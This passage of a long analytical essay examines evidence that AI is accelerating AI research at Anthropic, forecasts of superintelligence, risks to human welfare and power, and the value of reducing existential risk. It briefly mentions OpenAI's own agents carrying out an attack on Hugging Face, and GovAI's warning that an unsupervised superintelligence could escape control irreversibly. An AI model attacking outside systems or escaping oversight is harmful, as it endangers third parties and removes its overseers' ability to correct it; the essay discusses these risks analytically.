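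Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research is led by its model, Claude. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how much faster research became. If the tasks must be done in sequence and AI does 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% takes as long as before, so the whole process is only 1.35 times as fast.

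METR's time horizon, an independent measure, is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore can't show whether the newest models are improving faster than the old trend.

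On 5 November METR published the most important evidence so far, after 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The baseline period began in March 2024 (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR included unreleased models and measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.

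Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions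 matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Toby Ord interprets the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, he gets a speed-up of only 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left unredacted. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so it may partly have been catching up. All of these figures come from tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

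Staff surveys add little evidence. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that results from a similar survey were little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size and wording and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. A large individual gain can also leave the overall gain modest. If employees became 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would speed up by a factor of about 1.8.

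These findings superseded Anthropic's own conclusion from the summer. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the baseline pace of progress, and its public risk report in August denied that AI had yet sped up its research that much. The private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

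Anthropic then changed its position in the documents for its stock-market listing. On 2 November it warned that it might soon reach the threshold, and on 10 November it treated the threshold as reached, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports. In the first filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed a large increase in its research speed too late, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). A company selling shares has a reason to exaggerate how powerful its technology is, but this probably doesn't explain the whole change, because in August Anthropic's public account was more modest than its private one.

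### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubling of pace does not prove that an explosion has begun, because handing work from people to AI could double the pace once without further acceleration if later discoveries get harder quickly enough. In September, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their model with existing data. From a rough calculation, they concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be strengthening.

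*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of AI progress alone can mislead us about whether an intelligence explosion is under way. Its model has a baseline rate of research, a term for how hard the next improvement is to find, and a feedback term that responds to earlier gains after a delay. A high baseline rate gives fast progress even when the feedback is too weak to offset the growing difficulty. If the delay is long, progress can look slow even though the feedback is already strong enough to offset it. Measuring the feedback would require data on how much each new model adds to research output, the kind of information companies keep secret.

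METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and research ideas, and found none likely to stop the acceleration in the next year. Rodriguez reports that METR also couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months, though its view had changed several times during the investigation. In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said models still couldn't build their successors without human intervention but might soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

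A larger group had argued in a GovAI paper in September that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. The group included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that automated researchers could add the equivalent of millions. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and the limits imposed by tasks that are hard to automate. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about how their companies use AI, but those companies benefit when people believe AI is about to become very powerful. Hinton and Bengio's support is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

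Sceptics argue that an intelligence explosion should already be visible if the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points to flat results on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks. METR's later findings weaken his case but don't refute it, because they mostly concern tasks that are easy to grade.

The 2026 evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. It is much weaker evidence about whether *r* is high enough for the speed-up to keep growing after full automation.

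### Forecasts of when

Forecasts of advanced AI often differ in what they predict as well as when they expect it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, a narrower achievement. Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave their views on superintelligence after METR's report.

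| Source | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a one-in-three chance within a year |
| Greenblatt, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Much more likely than he had thought within one to two years |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning | Company target of March 2028 |
| FRI's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
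| FRI's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The FRI medians leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives or comes after 2100. The experts' median probability that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%. Combining this with the median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Different definitions don't explain the gap between this and the fast forecasts, because superintelligence would almost certainly meet FRI's definition of AGI. Shlegeris gives a one-in-three chance within a year to something harder to achieve than the AGI that the experts expect around the middle of the century.

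The FRI panel answered before the evidence from the summer and autumn appeared, and resolved questions from the 2022 tournament show that its experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. Greenblatt also underestimated it, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These errors are good reasons to move the slow forecasts earlier, but they are not enough to justify Shlegeris's figure, which requires the acceleration to continue through several stages that nobody has observed. Superintelligence before 2030 and a world still without it in 2050 are both plausible enough to matter to someone making plans in late 2026.

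### Less time to correct mistakes

An explosion would make it more dangerous to notice a problem late. At OpenAI, the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged more than two months before the company traced the attack to its own agents. At twice the earlier pace of progress, AI improves as much in two months as it previously did in four. If an explosion compressed ten years of progress into one, two months would bring 20 months' worth of improvement, and a laboratory might use the faulty system to build several successors before noticing the fault. According to GovAI's paper, people may have little or no oversight of automated research, so a superintelligent system could escape control irreversibly. An explosion would also concentrate transition risk into a few years or even months, when it might otherwise have been spread over decades of gradual change.

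Small differences between competitors would grow as well. If progress became ten times faster, a company's three-month lead over its rival would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. According to GovAI's paper, a lead like this could become decisive and weaken the checks between companies, states and branches of government, and even the prospect of one could provoke international conflict.

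AI could also speed up safety research, which might compensate for the shorter time. It would help most with problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding a flaw in code, and less with passing a law or agreeing a treaty. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. He thinks many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk very small. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

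Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. In the *r* = 2 example, if every doubling of software produces a new model, a 14-day pause is longer than the research itself from the eleventh round, and a 90-day pause is longer from the sixth. Progress could never exceed one doubling per pause, so even a fixed pause would prevent the runaway in the simple model. But a 14-day pause would do little to slow the early rounds, and a pause at one company does not bind its competitors.

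If humanity survives the transition, ambient risk may then fall, depending on whether defenders get AI tools for designing vaccines, detecting new pathogens and finding software flaws before attackers do, and whether they deploy them widely. An intelligence explosion would leave less time to arrange this.

### How quickly AI could cure disease

The largest promised benefit for people now alive is medical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He started his career as a biologist and knows how slow the research is, but he also runs a company that would profit if others shared his belief.

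Suppose, as a round illustration, that a typical new drug takes 13 years: four for discovery, two for laboratory and animal tests, six for human trials and one for regulatory review. If AI made discovery ten times as fast and halved the time for laboratory and animal tests, the total would still be 8.4 years, because the trials and review would still take seven. A drug approved by September 2031, five years after Amodei's essay, would therefore have had to enter human trials in 2024. One approved by the ten-year date, September 2036, would have to enter them by 2029.

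Clinical trials can go faster, as they did for the Covid vaccines. Governments paid for manufacturing in advance, developers overlapped the stages of testing, and the virus was spreading so widely that trials quickly recorded enough infections. Trials for slow diseases can't go this fast. A six-month trial can't show whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease for ten years unless a blood test or brain scan reliably predicts the outcome, and confirming that it does requires long studies. Simulated patients could eventually replace some experiments, but developers would need biological data to build the simulations and real patients to check them.

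AI may do more to produce new treatments by reducing failures in drug trials than by shortening the trials. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved. If AI chose candidates so well that only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. Together with faster discovery, this could bring important new cures within ten years, particularly for diseases where doctors can see quickly whether a treatment works. Cures for most major diseases within five years would require regulators to accept far less human testing than now, and even ten years looks optimistic for diseases that develop slowly.

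Reviving a preserved person would probably also depend on slow physical experiments, even if AI produced the theory quickly. But a patient with two years to live would die during a ten-year delay, whereas someone already in storage would face ten more years of ambient risk. If an intelligence explosion brings treatments while the woman of 70 is alive, she may not need preservation until much later. If the treatments come too late for her, the explosion could still bring the means of revival sooner than ordinary research would.

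## Judging whether people who survive would have good lives

If humanity avoids extinction, the value of the future depends on how well people, animals and any conscious machines live. Past trends are mostly encouraging for humans but dreadful for farmed animals, and neither is a reliable guide to a world with superintelligence. Some writers expect the future to be close to the best possible, while others think it could contain more suffering than happiness.

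### What makes a life good

Philosophers have three main accounts of welfare. According to hedonism, a life goes well if its conscious experiences are pleasant. On preference theories, it goes well if the person gets what they want. On objective-list theories, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better, even for someone who doesn't care about them.

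Today the choice between the three accounts of wellbeing rarely matters. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) points out that giving someone health, money or education usually helps them on all three. Advanced technology could make the choice matter more. A civilisation able to design minds could fill its world with blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody. That world might be nearly ideal according to hedonism but nearly worthless according to an objective-list theory.

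A less exotic case is a rich, healthy and peaceful country where one ruler controls the AI systems that run everything. The systems choose people's work, censor what they can learn, and shape children to want the lives they will get. Nearly everyone reports being very satisfied.

| Account of welfare | Verdict on the controlled society |
|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Very good, if people feel as happy as they say |
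| Getting what one actually wants | Very good, because the systems fit people's wants to their lives |
| Getting what one would want if free and well informed | Doubtful, because many might reject this life if they knew how the ruler had shaped them |
| Objective goods | Poor in freedom and knowledge, perhaps good in health and friendship |

This country would score very well on income, life expectancy and reported satisfaction. But even a hedonist has reason to worry about it, because nobody could stop the ruler or a successor from making everyone miserable.

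### What the past shows

Human lives have become much longer and materially better. Global life expectancy was a little over 30 years in 1900 and is now about 73. Two centuries ago most people lived in extreme poverty, and today roughly one in ten does. Trends in violence are harder to judge. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen far since the Middle Ages, but the two world wars killed tens of millions of people, and the absence of another since could partly be luck. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) includes falling violence in a list of improvements, but qualifies it with "perhaps".

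Life-satisfaction surveys measure welfare more directly, but comparable ones go back only a few decades. People in richer countries generally report higher satisfaction. But in the United States, average reported happiness has hardly risen since the early 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled. People may judge their lives by a standard that rises with their neighbours' incomes, so their welfare may have risen more than their reported happiness.

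None of these measures counts animals. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025, on MacAskill's figures, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year, or nearly nine for every human alive. He thinks these animals' suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare, though nobody knows how to measure a chicken's suffering against a person's happiness.

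Factory farming is also a warning about how great suffering can arise. Hardly anyone who buys cheap chicken wants the bird to suffer, but farmers found a cheaper way to produce something people wanted, and the chickens had no way to object. Workers, women and enslaved people helped win their own rights by protesting, striking and organising. Chickens can't, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

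Another reason to doubt that human progress will continue after superintelligence is that liberal societies may have spread partly because they did better economically, when employers needed educated workers and governments needed productive taxpayers. If AI does nearly all the work, treating people well may no longer make a country richer or stronger. MacAskill gives this economic advantage as one possible explanation of past moral progress. Another is that liberal values won through historical accident. If either explanation is right, we should not expect the trend to continue by itself.

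Long-range forecasts have a poor record even without such a break. Kruus cites Philip Tetlock's two decades of research on political and economic experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Well-known calculations of the value of humanity's future assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Kruus also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only later. That rules out a detailed forecast but allows weaker claims, such as that most conscious beings will go on trying to avoid pain.

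### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most futures, including many that we would find wonderful, would fall far short of the best available. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future, in which things go better than in 99.99% of cases, has a value of 1. A future is "mostly great", with a value above 0.5, if it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

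Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, on a restored Earth or beyond it. War has ended, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Such a world could still lose most of the value within its reach, in ways its inhabitants might never notice:

- It could be far too small. If more good lives always make the world better, a perfect society throughout the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because there are about 20 billion galaxies that we could affect.
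- People could own digital minds as they own software today, and leave them much worse off than they could have been.
- People could act on the wrong account of welfare, for example by giving up friendship and achievement for bliss, or the reverse.
- Whoever reached other star systems first could claim them, and then waste them.
- A majority could ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban many recreational drugs.

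One such error can be enough to ruin the result if a society's overall value comes from multiplying its scores together. The scores below are illustrative, and the two societies differ only in how they treat digital minds.

| Moral question | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of digital minds | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Understanding of welfare | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Size of the population | 0.9 | 0.9 |
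| Use of resources in space | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prevention of suffering | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of the scores | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Product of the scores | 0.59 | 0.07 |

Society B's average score looks respectable, but its value is about a ninth of Society A's. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, a future's value is the product of five scores, each a random number between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand futures reach about 0.48. A typical future is therefore worth a small fraction of an exceptionally good one.

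The result depends on two assumptions that a critic could reject. One is that the scores should be multiplied. A world of happy, free people who are all rather alike may be missing something, but it seems wrong to say that their happiness is therefore worth almost nothing. The other is that the scores are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think carefully about suffering. If all five scores were always equal, the average product would be one-sixth, more than five times as high as when they are independent.

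Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that doesn't rely on multiplication. If value grows in proportion to the resources used to produce it, a mostly great future has to put most of the reachable universe to almost exactly the best use. Setting a ceiling on how good the future can be avoids this requirement, because a modest utopia could already come close to the ceiling. But if goods and bads are counted separately, a huge civilisation would have to be almost free of suffering. If it spread over 10²² stars, misery throughout just one star system would be enough to stop it from being mostly great. Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling is less demanding, but it has the odd result that a tiny change in the balance can move a vast future from no better than extinction to nearly perfect.

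These arguments apply only to moral views on which futures can be placed on a numerical scale, and many people may not hold such views. They also matter far more on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view. Leaving galaxies empty is no loss to anyone alive today, and a common-sense utopia might be close to the best future existing people could have.

MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5–10% of the best feasible one, up from below 1% in his book *What We Owe the Future*. But in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could be wildly better than today's world, and that all the joy in it would be real.

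### Why people might reach it anyway

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers found them. The optimistic case is that people would learn what to aim for by reflecting, become willing to pay for it as they grew richer, and settle their remaining disagreements through trade.

Much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and superintelligent advisers could tell them who is right. Such advisers could also find mistakes in moral reasoning that no human has noticed. But people who start from different values might reflect carefully and end up further apart, and many would ignore advice they disliked. A participant in the discussion with Moorhouse worried that AI may learn philosophy badly because training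 works best where answers are quick and easy to check. Persuasive but mistaken advisers could leave people worse informed than they would be with no advisers.

Wealth could make people more generous, because a person can use only so many houses, while someone who wants to help others can always help more. If everyone became a million times richer, even people with only a weak wish to do good might spend most of their money on it. Billionaires' giving today offers little support for this. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Future technology would also give people new selfish things to buy, such as thousands of extra years of life.

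Trade is the most persuasive part of the case, because it doesn't require people to agree about what is good. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People who care about digital minds could also pay those who don't to treat them well, if that were cheap. Trade works less well between two groups that each want all the resources for their own purpose.

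Threats could undo these gains. For example, a rival could threaten to torture animals unless someone who cares about them pays. If carrying out threats used 1% of all resources, and each unit of bad counted as much as 100 units of good, the total would be slightly negative even if everyone used the other 99% perfectly. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. Trade would need enforceable agreements, protection against extortion, and power spread widely enough that people with good values have something to bargain with.

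### Bad futures in which humanity survives

Concentrated power would remove that last condition. With AI to run the economy, the police and the army, a small group could rule without much cooperation from anyone else. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might disobey, and the dictators themselves eventually died. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how technology could also keep death from ending a regime. AI systems don't age, people could reset them if their goals drifted, and life extension could keep a leader in office indefinitely. Unchecked rulers have often done terrible things, but no regime has yet made itself permanent. Some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts thought that even a global dictator might reflect, discover what is good and bring it about. That is possible, but everyone's future would then depend on one person's willingness to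 change their mind.

People could also lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human managers, leading others to copy it. As wages shrink, governments would collect less tax from workers, and as machines replace soldiers and officials, governments would need fewer people's cooperation. They would then have less reason to keep the public content, even if elections continued. The evidence is indirect. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens, though they dispute how strong the effect is. Anthropic reports that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, which shows how fast a company can delegate skilled work, although people still supervise it.

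Assadi describes a future that almost nobody would have chosen, which comes about because competition rewards whatever spreads best. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly all hunter-gatherers took up farming, moved away or died. Digital minds could change in the same way but much faster, since the most productive could copy themselves. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

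Three things could prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation between rival powers, or technology that favours defence so much that a society could safely ignore its competitors. If an unchosen future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. For illustration, suppose there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong cooperation given that, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. Multiplying these gives 21%, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first. It is open to doubt whether such a future would be inevitable, because many practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage have lasted a long time. Assadi answers that technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate these practices, and that competition may have time to do so if technological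 progress ever stops.

A future that nobody chose need not be bad, since competition also helped produce much of what is good in the present world. But it would take luck for what spreads best to be exactly what is best. A world government strong enough to stop the competition would also make a permanent tyranny easier.

Digital minds could suffer even in a society that was kind to its human members. Their owners could copy them in enormous numbers, run them for a single task and then delete them, and would profit from believing that they feel nothing. Factory farming is the closest precedent. But we don't know whether software can be conscious at all, and if it can't, deleting it harms no one. Giving votes to digital minds that multiply quickly could also be a mistake. They would soon outnumber humans and could end up controlling nearly everything, which would be a disaster if human values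 matter in some special way.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which could happen without anyone wanting it. A powerful AI that was indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of sentient workers, or run detailed simulations of conscious beings, to serve some other goal. Suffering could also come from threats that are carried out, or from rulers with a cruel ideology. The main evidence that vast suffering can arise without intent comes from nature, because evolution has no purpose and yet filled the world with animals that starve, sicken and eat one another. Nobody has observed anything comparable in AI, so the probabilities are guesses. Even if each route is unlikely, the combined probability can be much higher. For example, if there were five independent routes with a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 10%.

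Not every s-risk is an existential catastrophe. If a future contained 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones, only one in ten billion would be miserable, but there would still be over a million billion miserable beings for every person now alive.

### Whether survival is good on balance

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) count all sentient beings and conclude that preventing human extinction does more good than harm. One approach they consider is adding up the welfare of every sentient being now on Earth and extrapolating from the total. Farmed and wild animals may make that total negative, but future technology could change what people need from animals, so the extrapolation is a weak basis for either optimism or pessimism.

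A better argument for a positive value is that nearly everyone prefers happiness to suffering, and very few people want suffering for its own sake. As people gain control over the world, they should therefore produce more happiness, and they can stop practices that cause suffering as a side effect once there is a cheap alternative. For example, good meat grown without animals could end most factory farming even if no one became more compassionate. This argument depends on the assumption that people with ordinary motives stay in charge.

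Survival also leaves later generations free to decide, with better knowledge, whether humanity should spread into space. That freedom is worth a great deal if they are wise and in control, but nothing if a tyrant or an indifferent AI has already decided. If humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering on Earth, and another civilisation might eventually settle the space that humans would have used, with better or worse results.

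Writers who give priority to reducing suffering object that the verdict depends on how much happiness is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, replying to Brauner and Grosse-Holz on the EA Forum, describe why reducing extinction risk could have a negative expected value. Suppose the expected future contains 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. If the two count equally, the balance is +19. If suffering counts ten times as much, the balance is +10, and if it counts a hundred times as much, it is −80. MacAskill provisionally gives suffering a weight between 4 and 10, so he could accept a far worse ratio than 20 to 1, but he should think the future bad if the ratio were below 4 to 1.

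Some effective altruists have put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one, which would make the future good on almost any weighting of the two. That estimate requires enormous confidence that nobody will create suffering on a large scale, and the history of farming doesn't support that confidence. But the future's expected value can be positive even if the most likely outcome is bad. If the future has a 10% chance of being worth +100 and a 90% chance of being worth −1, its expected value is about +9, although it will probably be slightly bad.

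Kruus raises a different doubt, that we may know too little to say whether the future will be good or bad. On the strong version of his claim, we have no more reason to expect a good future than a bad one, so the long-term future adds nothing to the expected value of preventing extinction. On the weak version, we are ignorant enough that our decisions should take this into account. He finds the strong version plausible and the weak one probable.

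The strong version goes too far, because the general wish to avoid suffering is at least some evidence about what people will do with more power. Even weak evidence matters when the stakes are this large. If a good and a bad future would be equally extreme, survival is immensely valuable if the good one has a 51% chance and immensely harmful if it has a 49% chance, but nobody can estimate the probability that precisely. The value of survival is more likely to be positive than negative if people keep control and suffering doesn't count many times more than happiness. If people lose control, their wish to avoid suffering is little evidence of what will happen, because they would not be making the decisions.

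## Calculating what a reduction in existential risk is worth

If the future is more likely to be good than bad, preventing extinction has positive value, but it could be worth anything from slightly more than curing malaria to trillions of times more. Bostrom's calculations put it near the top of that range. They depend on existential risk falling very low and staying there, which his critics doubt.

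### Bostrom's figures

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If a computer around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives. Even if only biological people count, with 10 billion living around each star, the loss is more than 10 trillion possible lives a second.

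Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument above looks like one for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the usable future, while extinction wastes all of it. If that future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of that length.

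Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes a similar case without assuming space settlement or digital minds. If Earth held a billion people at any time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Lowering the risk by one-millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting from impersonal concern for humanity.

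The argument relies on the impersonal view and assumes that future lives will usually be good, that value adds up across people, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. The multiplication also assumes that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe now will survive for the whole billion years.

### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects that last assumption. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. In the model, people alive now can lower the risk only in their own century.

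If humanity survives this century, it gains *v*. It then has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving the next century and gaining *v* again, and so on. Surviving this century is therefore worth

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the cut is worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The *r* cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but also shortens the future they would save. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of survival by 0.02, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century's value. Cutting it from 2% to 1.8% raises the chance by only 0.002, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's value.

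A tenth of a century is still worth a great deal. With 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so the cut adds 80 billion. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, assumes that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. By that standard, the cut would be as good a use of money as those charities even if it cost $8 trillion. The model counts mainly against the claim that even minute reductions in risk are better than anything else, because an action that removes a trillionth of this century's risk gains less than one year of life.

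Making later centuries more valuable than this one adds little to the gain from cutting risk if risk stays high. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the cut from 20% to 18% gains half of the present century's value. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5 times the present century's value. Under the same squared growth, cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth gains about 50,000 times the present century's value. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only 0.56 of the present century's value if risk starts at 20% and value stays constant. So people who think extinction is likely have a weaker case for the astronomical value of prevention than people who think it unlikely, unless they also expect the danger to end.

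### A time of perils

Many of them do expect that. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries instead of five, so cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% gains the value of 20 centuries, 200 times as much as before. Under these assumptions, higher present risk also makes prevention more valuable, since cutting a 2% risk by a tenth would gain only two centuries.

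The table shows how many centuries' worth of value we gain by cutting the risk from 20% to 18% under other assumptions. Thorstad gives the figures for every row except the top one, which comes from applying his formula to a single dangerous century.

| Centuries of 20% risk | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
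| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value falls quickly down the table because, at a 20% risk per century, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving 20 centuries. Prevention has astronomical value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low.

One reason to expect this is that rich societies can buy safety. In the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety. If the two effects are equally strong, safety output must grow 200 times as much as consumer goods output for risk to fall from 20% to 0.1%.

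Thorstad objects that consumption does not drive the largest risks. AI and engineered pathogens become more dangerous as technology improves, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others. One participant in the online discussion of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) thought the result depends mostly on whether safety research lowers risk fast enough. Wealth has helped with some dangers, as the Covid vaccines showed, but this falls far short of a 200-fold reduction in all of them.

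Settling space would protect humanity from an asteroid or supervolcano, since neither is likely to strike two planets at once. But Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence able to take over Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people who released a lethal pathogen here could probably get it there too. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, because a threat would take years to reach them, but he thinks they are many millennia away. If it took 2,000 years to establish them, the cut would gain only 0.4 centuries, even with a later risk of 0.1%. AI might bring them much sooner, in which case the argument from space depends on the argument from AI.

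Thorstad sets the AI argument aside in a footnote as too complicated for one paper. This is a serious gap because Ord attributes more than half of this century's risk to AI. A reply on the EA Forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that much of the danger from superintelligence may be transition risk. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might also remove other dangers. Bostrom adds that an advanced civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and better advice on handling them. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry gives the example of AI police enforcing a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

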